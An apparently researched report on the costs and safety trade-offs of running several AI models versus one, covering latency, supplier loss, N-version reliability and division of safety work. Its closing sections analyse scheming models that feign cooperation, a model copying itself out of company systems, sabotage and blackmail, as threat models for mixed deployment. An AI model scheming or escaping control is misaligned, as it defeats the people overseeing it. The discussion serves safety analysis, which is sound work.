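If a company queries several models at the same time, it has to wait for the slowest one before it has all the answers. Suppose each of three models takes more than ten seconds on 5 percent of queries, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is this slow is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

A pool that waits for every model to answer is slow almost three times as often as a single model. If another model then combines the answers, that step adds to the delay.

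A majority vote can avoid most of this delay by accepting an answer as soon as two models agree on it. When all three would give the same answer, the company waits more than ten seconds only if at least two models are slow, which happens 0.7 percent of the time, less often than with one model. The company has to wait for the third answer only when the first two differ, although it may still pay for that third answer every time.

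Companies that run several models on their own hardware can have them share one processor, or they can buy or rent more. *LLMBoost* (2025) reports that when several small models took turns on one processor, delay and memory use grew almost in proportion to the number of models. When each had its own processor, the group was faster than one model of twice the size.

Extra processors help less if the models are combined at every token, for example by averaging their probabilities for the next token before choosing it. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) found that running the models in parallel made this averaging only slightly faster than running them in turn. It proposes picking one model at random for each token, which gives statistically the same output with about as much computation as a single model. But this method produces no separate answers to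 compare, so the company can't take a majority vote or see when the models disagree. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes a compromise that combines the models only at selected points in the text and runs at close to the speed of one model.

### Integration, testing and staff

Someone also has to connect each model to the company's software and write the component that compares the answers. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) lists this component among the main additional costs of N-version programming, along with maintenance and trouble getting the versions to work together.

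Connecting a model can be very easy. TecAdmin's guide to replacing GPT-5 says most code needs only a change to the model's name. But some settings differ even between models from the same developer. GPT-5's replacements don't accept the instruction to reason "minimally" that GPT-5 did, and one of them can use outside tools only through the newer of two OpenAI interfaces. A company with three suppliers has to keep track of three sets of such details and may have to word its instructions differently for each model.

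It also has to retest whenever a model changes. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists changes at three suppliers, all scheduled within less than two weeks of each other. Anthropic tentatively planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, Google planned to redirect requests for two Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December, and OpenAI set 11 December as the last day for GPT-5 and several others. Google's change is the easiest to miss, because the customer's software keeps running while the answers, speed and cost change.

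Testing an updated Sonnet 5.5 on 500 past contracts would cost $20 in computing at the prices above. If the company has kept the other models' answers, it can also check whether the new version repeats more of their mistakes than the old one did, without paying to run those models again. Most of the expense is paying people to judge the answers and fix what has stopped working.

Researchers have measured computing costs in much more detail than the staff time needed to run a second system, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a second supplier takes up 12 days of an engineer's time each year, at $800 a day, or $9,600. A firm that sends 10,000 queries a year to Opus 5.5 at $0.080 each spends $800 on them, so the engineer costs twelve times as much as the model. A firm that small may find a second supplier too expensive even if the supplier charges almost nothing. For a firm with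 10 million queries, the same work adds 1.2 percent to a bill of $800,000. Users also need time to learn which mistakes each model tends to make.

Every supplier that receives confidential data is another place it can leak from. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing a customer's files, and the risks are independent, using three suppliers raises the chance to almost 3 percent. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that American hospitals generally can't let patient data leave their control, so they can often use only models that run on their own machines.

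A hospital can add models of that kind without giving any outside company access, but they are less accurate than larger ones. Across the six developers in the study, the smaller model scored 8.7 percentage points below the larger one on average. On the three tests that allowed the comparison, the gap grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the models had to answer without a list of options, which is closer to what a doctor would ask of them.

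### What else the money could buy

A company that can afford a pool could instead spend the same money on its best model. The pool in the contract example costs $0.146. For that amount, Opus 5.5 could write 5,300 tokens instead of 2,000, which leaves much more room for reasoning before it answers. Or it could write almost two summaries. In most experiments, extra answers from the best model have helped more than answers from a mixture of models.

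In one of the five coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 47 to 99 percent. Clearer instructions helped just as much, with an overall success rate of 99.6 percent across ten better-structured descriptions of the same problem. This task was unusual. On most of the five, the model nearly always succeeded whatever the effort, so more reasoning would have wasted money.

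A single model will also use only so much money. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five leading models between $1 and $50 for each accounting task. Scores rose with the budget, especially for expensive models such as Claude Fable 5, for which $1 buys very few tokens. But with the larger budgets, the models typically finished without spending all the money. Once the best model stops using its budget, the company can rerun it from scratch or try a different model, so a second model becomes a more reasonable purchase.

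### When a second system costs little

Most of these costs shrink if the second system does little work. The next table continues the contract example, with GPT-6.2 Sol or the three-model pool giving a second opinion on summaries from Opus 5.5.

| Arrangement | Cost per 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $80 |
| Second opinion from Sol on 5% of contracts | $82 |
| Second opinion from the pool on 5% of contracts | $87 |
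| Second opinion from Sol on every contract | $120 |
| The pool on every contract, without Opus 5.5 | $146 |

Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This saves money but misses the cases in which the first model is confidently wrong. A company can instead consult a second model when the stakes are high, for example on every contract worth more than a million dollars. That would catch some confident mistakes where they would do the most damage, and the company wouldn't have to measure the model's confidence.

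Resolving disagreements between the models will probably cost more than running the second one. Suppose Sol reviews 50 of the 1,000 contracts and its answers differ from the first model's on 10. If a person paid $40 an hour spends three minutes on each of those 10, the work costs $20, ten times what the company paid for Sol's reviews.

A standby model, which takes over only if the main one is unavailable, uses even less computing because it normally answers no queries. But the company still has to connect, test and update it. After 11 December, requests to GPT-5 produce an error, and OpenAI doesn't redirect them to a newer model. A company that set up GPT-5 as its backup and then forgot about it might discover this only when its main model fails.

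One way to prevent this is to send the standby 1 percent of ordinary work. If the accuracy gap between the two models were the same as the gap between Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the medical questions, overall accuracy would fall by 0.015 percentage points. With that pair, the bill would also fall slightly, since DeepSeek V4 Flash costs a seventh as much as Qwen 3.7 Plus.

### What a second supplier is worth when the first drops out

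Companies had two warnings in 2026 that they can lose access to a model that still works. The first came on 12 June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reports that the government cited security concerns and that the ban would have applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July.

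Buying Fable 5 through several cloud companies would not have helped, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), a Greek trade report. Using several clouds protects a customer if one data centre or cloud contract fails, but an order to the developer affects every cloud that sells the model.

The damage was probably limited, because few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been on the market. The order also covered only the two newest models, so an older Claude model could have been the backup. Access to a second developer's system would have been much more valuable if the order had come a year later or had covered everything Anthropic sells.

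The second warning concerned Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and that it would provide Cursor with no new models in the meantime.

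Cursor could withstand losing OpenAI because it already had other suppliers. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served only 5 percent of its customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), and a co-founder of Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Customers who relied on OpenAI could connect their own OpenAI accounts, but these would not work with features such as autocomplete and background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

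The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access beyond 12 November, then agreed in early December to keep supplying the tool, now called Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Having other suppliers may have strengthened SpaceX's position in the talks, but neither side published the financial terms. A customer with a tested standby could have waited and avoided an unnecessary rush in September to move everything to another model.

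Ordinary price changes give companies another reason to test a second supplier's systems. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per token read and two and a half times as much per token written. For a query the size of the contract example, the cost rises from $0.0065 to $0.020. A customer who has already tested alternatives can compare them immediately. In this case, the cheapest alternative may also come from OpenAI. Its smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $0.002 for the same query, though it would have to do the job well enough.

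Whether a standby is worth its cost depends on how likely an interruption is, how long it lasts and how much the standby would save. Let p be the chance of an interruption in a given year, d its length in days and L the loss per day that the standby would prevent. The standby pays for itself if

p × d × L > its yearly cost.

If there is a 10 percent chance each year of an 18-day interruption, a standby that costs $9,600 a year has to prevent losses of at least $5,300 per day of interruption to be worth the money. Nobody can estimate the chance of an interruption well from two events, one of which ended before any customer lost access. But to estimate the daily losses a standby would prevent, a company can turn off its main model for an afternoon and compare how much work gets done with the standby and with no model at all.

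## What is lost when safety work and training are divided among several systems?

Dividing safety work and training among several AI systems leaves less of both for each system. The loss depends on how much extra effort would improve a system's safety, and on how much of the work the systems can share.

### A fixed budget divided by three

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diverse software is more robust. His model rests on three assumptions. Complex software is harder to make reliable than simple software, the last few faults are much harder to find than the first ones, and every project has a limited budget. A formula that fits the first two gives the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing:

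exp(−kCt / E).

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort put into it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. Under the third assumption, as Bagchi explains in the lecture notes *Software Fault Tolerance*, a team writing n versions has to divide its effort n ways. With three versions, each gets a third of the effort and fails three times as often as a single version given all of it.

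*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's work, asks students to apply this to a component that would run for an average of ten years before failing if it got the whole budget. Its probability of running for one year without failure is exp(−0.1), or 0.905. For a version built with a third of the budget, the probability is exp(−0.3), or 0.741. The first two rows below answer the exercise, and the last two extend it. All four assume that the versions fail independently.

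| Arrangement, with the same total budget | Chance of no failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One version with all the effort | 0.905 |
| Three versions, of which two must work (majority vote) | 0.833 |
| Three versions, of which one must work | 0.983 |
| Three versions, all of which must work | 0.407 |

Dividing the effort makes the vote worse than the single version. Dividing the effort helps if one working version is enough, as when a company can see that its main model has stopped responding and switches to another. The last row applies if any single failure is enough to cause the harm, for example if three developers each guard a dangerous model and a thief needs to steal only one. There are then three times as many systems to protect and each fails three times as often, so the overall failure rate is nine times as high.

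The vote's disadvantage disappears when the versions are reliable enough. If the single version fails with a small probability p, each cheaper version fails with a probability of about 3p, and the vote fails with a probability of about 3 × (3p)², or 27p². Because p is squared, the vote's failure probability falls faster than p does. The exact formula shows that the vote is more reliable than the single version when p is below about 4.4 percent. The ten-year component's failure probability is below that level if it only has to work for five months.

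A common-cause failure can undo this. The next table also extends Sha's model, and its last column covers the case in which a third of each version's failures come from a cause that affects all three versions at once.

| Single version fails | Vote fails, independent versions | Vote fails, a third of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 0.26% | 1.1% |
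| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.10% |

At high reliability, a vote among several versions is far better than a single version if their failures are independent. But if a third of their failures are shared, the vote never does better than the single version. Each version fails about three times as often as the single version would, so the shared failures alone are as frequent as all of the single version's failures.

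Sha's formula may overstate what concentrated effort achieves. It assumes that tripling the effort cuts the failure rate to a third. If tripling it only cut the rate by a factor of 1.7, the square root of 3, the vote in the one-year example would have a reliability of 0.932 and beat the single version. Returns can be even lower late in testing.

Under Sha's assumption, a vote among three versions of a program is worth the extra effort if it fails less than a third as often as the average version. Votes among Knight and Leveson's missile programs failed only a nineteenth as often. Votes among the programs that Ron and colleagues had AI agents write failed slightly more than a third as often, with an average of 131 failures per vote and 387 per program. But neither experiment measured how often a single version would have failed if it had received three times the effort.

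### Which safety work has to be repeated

The model also leaves out any benefit that work on one version has for another. That makes it too pessimistic for AI, where much safety work consists of methods that anyone can use once they are published. The table is a rough division of five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Helps every model | Has to start again for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Writing the tasks and the marking rules | Running the tasks and judging the results |
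| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Collecting known attacks | Finding new attacks that work on this model, and checking the fixes |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) | Methods and software | Working out what the parts of this model do |
| Monitoring | Deciding what to watch for | Setting alarm levels and investigating alarms |
| Security | Standards and techniques | Protecting this model's files, and the staff and buildings around them |

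Every new release also requires repeating at least part of the work in the last column. A hospital that uses three models for discharge letters can write one set of test cases for all of them, but a doctor has to read three sets of letters. The hospital leaves most of the interpretability and security work to the developers, unless it runs open-weight models on its own machines.

Suppose 300 safety researchers are split evenly among three developers, and half their work helps every model. If they publish that half and don't duplicate one another's projects, each model benefits from the equivalent of 150 researchers doing general work and 50 doing work specific to that model. That equals 200 researchers, compared with 300 if all of them worked on a single model and 100 if the developers shared nothing.

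Sharing work among the versions changes the result in Sha's model. With two thirds of the full effort behind each version, the vote in the one-year example scores 0.947, compared with 0.905 for the single version. The vote scores higher than the single version if just over a fifth of the work helps all three versions. This calculation extends the model but still assumes that the versions fail independently, which shared work makes less likely. For example, if three developers rely on the same published test for deception and the test misses one kind, all three models can pass with the same flaw.

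Companies do share some safety work. Amazon says in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that it publishes findings at safety conferences and draws on what academic institutions present there. It is much harder to find out how many hours of safety work fall into each column of the table.

### How much safety work there is to divide

Developers publish little that would let an outsider compare their safety staff or spending. The shares of computing cited in the debate are mostly promises, proposals and assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which a leading developer spends 50 percent of its computing on making models more capable, 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety research. The 5 percent doesn't come from any company's accounts.

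Gan also cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research with capability research and all other uses. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

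The range from 5 percent to a third matters because the total amount of safety work isn't fixed. Three developers that each have a third of the computing power and spend 15 percent of it on safety would each do as much safety research as one developer that has all of it and spends 5 percent. Dividing the industry this way wouldn't reduce safety work per model if it tripled the share spent on safety, but would reduce it by more than Sha's model implies if competition pushed that share down.

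In Gan's model, unlike Sha's, safety knowledge grows with the share of computing that goes to safety research, whatever the total amount. Gan assumes this for a single developer whose computing grows over time. If it also held between developers, a company with a third of the chips would learn as fast as one with all of them, provided both devoted the same share to safety, and dividing the industry would not slow anyone's safety research. That seems too optimistic for experiments that need a minimum number of chips, but it may be reasonable for work that depends mainly on a few people's ideas.

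In Gan's main scenario, moving computing from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, a relative cut of 32 percent. In a less dangerous version, the probability falls from 25 to 14 percent, a relative cut of 44 percent. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. These figures rest on judgements about the risk, so they don't show that real safety research would have this effect. But if extra safety work can achieve anything like these reductions, dividing it among several systems could be a serious loss.

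The real shares would be hard to measure because safety research is difficult to distinguish from capability research. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. This gives a developer a commercial reason to keep some of it secret, and secret work helps only one model.

### Rivals as testers

Several developers may also find flaws that one would miss. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran alignment tests on each other's models, looking for behaviour the developer didn't intend, and published the findings. A reader of the LessWrong post *The Case for Mixed Deployment* hopes that the two will continue, and suggests that a government body or non-profit could organise such cross-testing for all developers.

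Whether a rival's tests are more useful than extra tests by the developer depends on how many of the same flaws the two teams miss. Suppose the developer's testers miss 40 percent of the flaws in a model, and doubling their work would cut that to 20 percent. A rival's testers, with the same amount of work as the first team originally did, would also miss 40 percent. If the teams miss flaws independently, only 16 percent get past both. But flaws that are hard for one team to find are often hard for the other too. In this example, the rival's tests are the better choice only if they catch more than half of the flaws the first team missed.

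A single developer could have different testers work on the same model, by hiring outsiders or keeping two of its own teams apart, and so concentrate all of this work on one model. But rivals have expertise that few others have, because they have built comparable systems, and they have a motive to find each other's mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions both points. Competition can lead developers to scrutinise one another's systems, and to publish safety work to look more responsible. With only one project, fewer people would have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice.

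The tests also take time from other work. If each of three developers tests all three models, nine teams have to run tests, when three could cover every model once. Developers can spend less time on this by limiting cross-tests to the flaws that would do the most harm or the models that most people use.

### A simple fallback instead of a second full system

Sha's answer to the budget problem was to make the second system much simpler than the first. In a car with power steering, for example, the power assistance makes steering easy, but it is complicated and can fail. Because the driver must never lose control of the wheels, the car also has a mechanical connection that works without power. This fallback meets the safety requirement but doesn't provide the comfort of power steering.

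The University of Illinois slides compare this design with a three-way vote over 15 years, using the same ten-year component and a backup with a tenth of its complexity. Every component gets the full effort, so nothing is lost by dividing the budget. The component alone has a 0.223 probability of surviving 15 years. A vote among three such components has a lower probability, 0.127, because by then more than one of them has usually failed. The component with the simple backup has a probability of 0.892.

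The fallback also does well when total effort is fixed. Suppose the main component gets 90 percent of the effort and the fallback gets 10 percent. Over one year, the main component's chance of working falls only from 0.905 to 0.895. The fallback's chance is 0.905, because it has a tenth of the complexity and gets a tenth of the effort. The chance that at least one of them works is 0.990, compared with 0.983 for three full versions built with the same total effort. These figures extend the slides' example and assume that the two components fail independently.

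They also assume that a check detects when the main component has failed. A check that catches only some failures is still useful. In this example, the arrangement beats a single version with the whole budget if the check catches more than about 11 percent of the main component's failures. The more common problem may be false alarms, which replace good answers with the fallback's poorer ones.

It is easy to check whether a list is sorted. In another example from the University of Illinois slides, a student named Joe has to write a sorting program. He knows a slow method well and has a 50 percent chance of getting a fast one right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe can be sure of at least a B by writing a program that runs the fast method, checks whether the result is in order, and uses the slow method if it isn't.

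Some AI applications have simple fallbacks. If an agent that pays a company's invoices behaves strangely, a short program can freeze the payments and call an accountant. A hospital can replace a faulty discharge letter with a form that a nurse fills in. Such a fallback costs less to build and test than a second language model, and it is unlikely to share the first model's flaws because the two have so little in common.

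The hard part is usually recognising a bad answer. A program can check whether a list is in order, but not whether a summary has left out an important risk. A fallback may also be too limited to replace the main system for long. If a company loses its AI supplier for 18 days, freezing its payment system may keep it safe on the first afternoon, but it still needs another model that can do the work.

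### What it costs to train several models

Training a leading model is expensive, and running it for one more user is cheap. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into three parts. The largest is pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. Answering each query costs little compared with either. The average cost of an answer is therefore roughly

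(training cost / number of answers) + cost of running the model once.

If three developers share the market equally and each pays the full cost of training, together they spend three times as much on training as one developer serving the whole market would. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and they report that spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling each year.

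The developers could instead divide one training budget and each build a smaller model. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over the previous 15 years. At that rate, it triples in a little over nine months. Three developers, each with a third of the chips, could therefore train today what one developer with all the chips could have trained about nine months ago. This rough conversion leaves out improvements in training methods.

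Division may harm research less than it harms training runs. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the computing it spends on capability research still progresses at 71 percent of its former speed. By the same rule, one with a third of the computing would progress at 58 percent. Three such developers would together do 1.7 times as much research as one with all the computing, but only if they shared their results and didn't repeat each other's work. Gan assumed this rule, and nobody knows whether it holds for developers of very different sizes.

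Large developers also find it easier to get data and talent. High-quality public text is running out, so companies with private stores of emails, searches and photos have an advantage. Many publishers now block the programs that collect training text. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. Researchers tend to prefer employers with enough computing power for them to work on the most advanced models.

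A developer can also spread its costs over several kinds of model. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* argues that one developer can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several developers could make one each. A buyer could then get a varied set of models at a low price, but they would all come from one developer and would probably share much of their data and that developer's blind spots.

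These forces had not produced a monopoly by the end of 2024. By then, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra call the competition fierce but warn that economies of scale may later concentrate the market further. In the journal version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2025) mention possible natural monopolies, which are markets that one company can supply more cheaply than two.

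Forethought explains why high training costs don't necessarily leave only one developer. If the market pays more than twice what it costs to train a model, a second developer can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. With training costs of $1 billion and revenue of $5 billion after running costs, as many as five equal developers could break even. Together they would spend $5 billion on training, when one developer could have spent $1 billion. Forethought accepts that a single developer might be more efficient, but says competition could produce enough innovation to offset the extra spending.

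### Several models from one training run

Developers can avoid most of the extra cost by making models differ only after pre-training. According to *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, using N different pre-training methods would be prohibitively expensive because each would need a separate run. But a developer can pre-train one model, copy it, and fine-tune each copy on different data or towards a different goal. The developer can also give the copies different instructions, or adjust their internal signals in different ways while they run.

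If pre-training costs 100 units and fine-tuning costs 5, one finished model costs 105 units. Three models fine-tuned from the same base cost 115, only about 10 percent more, while three models built separately cost 315.

Copies of one model that are fine-tuned on different data still share their pre-training data, architecture and any flaws that come from them. Fine-tuning the copies differently may help against a bad habit that arose in fine-tuning, such as flattering the user. It helps less if the copies all learned the same false fact from the internet, or share a weakness that an attacker planted in the pre-training data. Testers also have to examine each copy, because fine-tuning can introduce new flaws. They can, however, reuse some of what they learned about the shared base.

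*The Case for Mixed Deployment* accepts the further cost of funding more than one safety technique. A developer that relies on one model should put its research money into the technique that works best, but one that relies on several should also fund a somewhat worse technique if it is likely to succeed where the best one fails. In Sha's terms, this deliberately divides the research budget. It makes sense only if the second technique fails on different cases, which developers may not be able to tell before paying for it.

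### Dividing a fixed amount of data

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested what happens when several models have to share a fixed amount of training text. They were studying model collapse, which can happen when new models learn from the output of older ones and mistakes accumulate until the output becomes narrow and inaccurate. New models increasingly learn this way as more of the text on the internet comes from AI.

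Hodel and West began with identical copies of a small language model and divided a set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, each model wrote continuations of its share of the original text. The researchers pooled the output, divided it equally again, and used it to train the models for the next round. They repeated this for ten rounds, keeping the total amount of text the same however many models shared it. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted text from the original source.

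Dividing the data hurt performance at first. After training on the original text, the single model did best because it had seen all of it, and the group of 16 did worst. But the single model deteriorated quickly once it began learning from its own output, while the group of 16 improved. The single model had the best average performance only over the first two or three rounds, depending on the type of model, and a group of four did best over all ten.

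The best number of models grew with model size. When Hodel and West used models almost three times as large, the single model collapsed more sharply, and a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models. Hodel and West suggest that a model's own output contains little that is new to it, while models with different training can still learn from each other.

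The result is a reason not to judge division only by how models perform when they are new. But the models were tiny by current standards, with at most about 350 million parameters, and real developers don't train mostly on unfiltered output from the previous round. Developers' training texts also overlap, so they lose less data than the models in the experiment did and probably gain less diversity. In additional tests, Hodel and West found that a single model's early advantage could disappear when they combined different model families instead of dividing the data.

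### One large project or several

The largest version of this question is whether Western countries should combine their leading AI developers into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Forethought, a research organisation, examined the proposal in what it calls a rough research note.

A merger would pool the safety staff, chips and security budgets that are now divided among competitors. Developers would also face less pressure to cut back on safety work in order to release a model before a rival does. Forethought agrees that a merger would probably reduce this pressure within the West, but doubts that the reduction would be large, because governments could regulate several developers instead, teams within one project could still compete, and rivals sometimes compete to be safer.

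In a race between the United States and China, one large project with all Western chips might get further ahead of China and then be able to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up. The large project could also be slower because of bureaucracy or because it tried fewer ideas. Forethought doesn't think anyone can say which effect would be larger.

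Division seems to do the most harm to security, since a thief needs to break into only one of the developers. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each. But it would be a more attractive target, and might provoke more serious attacks earlier. Some of the risk depends on the number of employees and buildings, which a merger wouldn't necessarily reduce. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several developers to the same standard.

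The main argument against one project is that it would concentrate power. The people who controlled it would have no Western competitor and would work closely with the government. They could limit everyone else's access to the most advanced AI, and few outsiders could discover whether someone had secretly made the system loyal to a small group. Forethought fears that this would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. The project could have checks, such as a duty to sell access to its models, but those in charge could abandon such rules more easily than they could escape competition.

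Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. Part of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10 percent, while in Gan's main scenario there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI if development continues at full speed. Someone who believes the higher figure has much more reason to accept concentrated power in return for more safety work on each system. The debate now also covers a joint project of several governments, the subject of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

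Forethought suggests an arrangement between the two extremes, in which a central project would carry out only pre-training and safety testing, then share its models with several companies that would fine-tune and sell them. This would keep most of the economies of scale and let safety researchers concentrate on one base model. Customers could choose between suppliers, and no single company would control access. But every product would inherit any flaws the testers missed in the base model, so if a hospital bought systems from three of these companies, all three could still fail on the same patient.

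## When is one more capable system safer than a mixed pool?

A single, more capable system is safer than a mixed pool when one faulty system can cause the harm. If any sound system in the pool can prevent the harm, the pool is usually safer.

Using several models can make a hospital safer at one task and less safe at another. If three models check every prescription and a pharmacist reviews any that one of them flags, a wrong dose goes unreviewed only if all three miss it. But if the same three models can all read patient records, any one of them can leak the records, and the other two can't undo the leak.

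### One pool, two very different risks

Suppose the hospital can use either one strong system, which has a 2 percent chance of a dangerous fault, or three weaker systems, each with a 5 percent chance. One of those 5 percentage points comes from a common cause, such as an error in data they all learned from, that makes all three faulty at once. Their other faults are independent. These numbers are invented.

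When the common cause is absent, each weaker system is faulty with probability 0.04 / 0.99, or about 0.0404. The chance that all three are faulty is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 0.010,

and the chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.0404)³ ≈ 0.125.

The table adds two cases that lie between these.

| The harm happens if | Strong system alone | Three weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| every system is faulty (one sound system prevents it) | 2.0% | 1.0% |
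| at least two of the three are faulty (a majority vote) | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| the one system that happens to get the case is faulty | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| any system is faulty (one faulty system causes it) | 2.0% | 12.5% |

Nearly all of the 1.0 percent in the top row comes from the common cause. If the weaker systems' faults were fully independent, all three would be faulty only about once in 8,000 cases. If the strong system were faulty in 0.5 percent of cases instead of 2 percent, it would be safer than the pool in every row.

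In the bottom row, the common cause slightly lowers the pool's risk, to 12.5 percent from the 14.3 percent it would be with independent faults. This is because every system is sound more often when faults coincide.

The hospital could also add the three weaker systems to the strong one. This can't increase the risk if one sound system is enough to prevent the harm, because all four can't be faulty at the same time more often than the strong one is faulty. But if one faulty system is enough to cause the harm, adding them can't reduce the risk. A buyer can rely on both conclusions without measuring how correlated the systems' faults are.

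### Permissions can change the answer

For many harms, the buyer decides which row of the table applies. Suppose three models handle a company's payments. If any of them can release money, one faulty model can pay a fraudster. Requiring all three to approve each payment lets one sound model stop the fraud. With the numbers above, this requirement cuts the risk from 12.5 to 1.0 percent using the same models.

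The rule also makes wrongful refusals more likely. If the models wrongly refuse good payments as often as they wrongly approve bad ones, and with the same common cause, at least one of them will refuse 12.5 percent of the good payments. For an invoice, that usually means a short delay. Refusing an emergency drug can kill the patient, so giving every model a veto would put the hospital back in the bottom row of the table.

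No approval rule can protect data that a faulty model has already read. The hospital can only let fewer systems read the records, or give each system a separate part of them so that a leak exposes less.

A simple fallback that can only stop the work can prevent harm but has few ways to cause it.

### When some systems may be working against their users

*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, a 2025 forum post, applies this reasoning to AI systems that might be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals). A company that can't fully trust any of its models has to choose between running many copies of the one it trusts most and running a mixture.

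*The Case for Mixed Deployment* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris on how guarding against scheming models differs from guarding against disloyal staff. He guesses that fewer than 1 percent of Google's employees are spies, so the company can base its security on most employees being honest. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the other copies probably are too.

Let s be the share of a company's AI systems that are scheming, and let F(s) be the probability of a catastrophe at that share. If the company uses copies of one model, s is either 0 or 1, while a mixture also allows values in between, so which is safer depends on the shape of F.

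If F is convex, it rises slowly at first and steeply later. Most of the danger comes from a pool made up almost entirely of schemers, and mixing models makes that less likely. F would have this shape if a few honest systems could expose the schemers. If F is concave, it rises steeply at first, because even a few schemers can do most of the damage. The company should then use only its most trusted model, which gives it the best chance of having no schemers. If F is a straight line, only the average share of schemers matters, and the most trusted model is again the best choice.

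The post gives a numerical example with one trusted model and nine suspicious ones. There is a 20 percent chance that all ten scheme and a 20 percent chance that none do. In the remaining 60 percent, the trusted model schemes with probability 10 percent and each suspicious one with probability 20 percent, independently of the others. The danger is

F(s) = s^η,

where a larger exponent η makes the curve more convex. With η = 5, a company in which half the systems scheme runs only 3 percent of the risk it would run if all of them did.

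Using only copies of the trusted model gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe (0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10). The best mixture, with about 19 percent of the work going to the trusted model and 9 percent to each of the others, lowers this to about 20 percent. The next table applies the same mixture to other shapes of F.

| How the danger grows | Trusted model alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| With the fifth power of the share (η = 5) | 26.0% | 20.1% |
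| With the square of the share (η = 2) | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| In proportion to the share (η = 1) | 26.0% | 30.9% |
| One schemer is as dangerous as ten | 26.0% | 72.8% |

In every cell, 20 points come from the possibility that all ten models scheme, which no mixture of them can reduce. With η = 5, the mixture removes almost all of the other 6 points.

The mixture lowers the risk by about 6 points in the top row but raises it by about 47 points in the bottom row. If one of these two rows is right, the trusted model is the safer choice when the bottom row has more than about an 11 percent chance of being the right one.

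The post nevertheless favours mixing, because one honest system seems more likely to be enough for safety than one scheming system is to be enough for a catastrophe. It acknowledges that leaked secrets, sabotaged research and blackmail count against mixing, and expresses hope that other precautions can deal with them. This is a judgement about what AI systems could do, and nobody has measured the shape of F.

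### How much does mixing help?

A reader who commented on the post doubts that mixing models helps much with some harms. Suppose an unsound model would have a 30 percent chance of copying itself out of the company's computers if every system the company ran were a copy of it. If the company picks one model and has an even chance of picking a sound one, the risk is 15 percent. If it splits the work between a sound model and an unsound one, it is certain to be running the unsound one, so the mixture is safer only if it cuts that model's chance of success to less than 15 percent.

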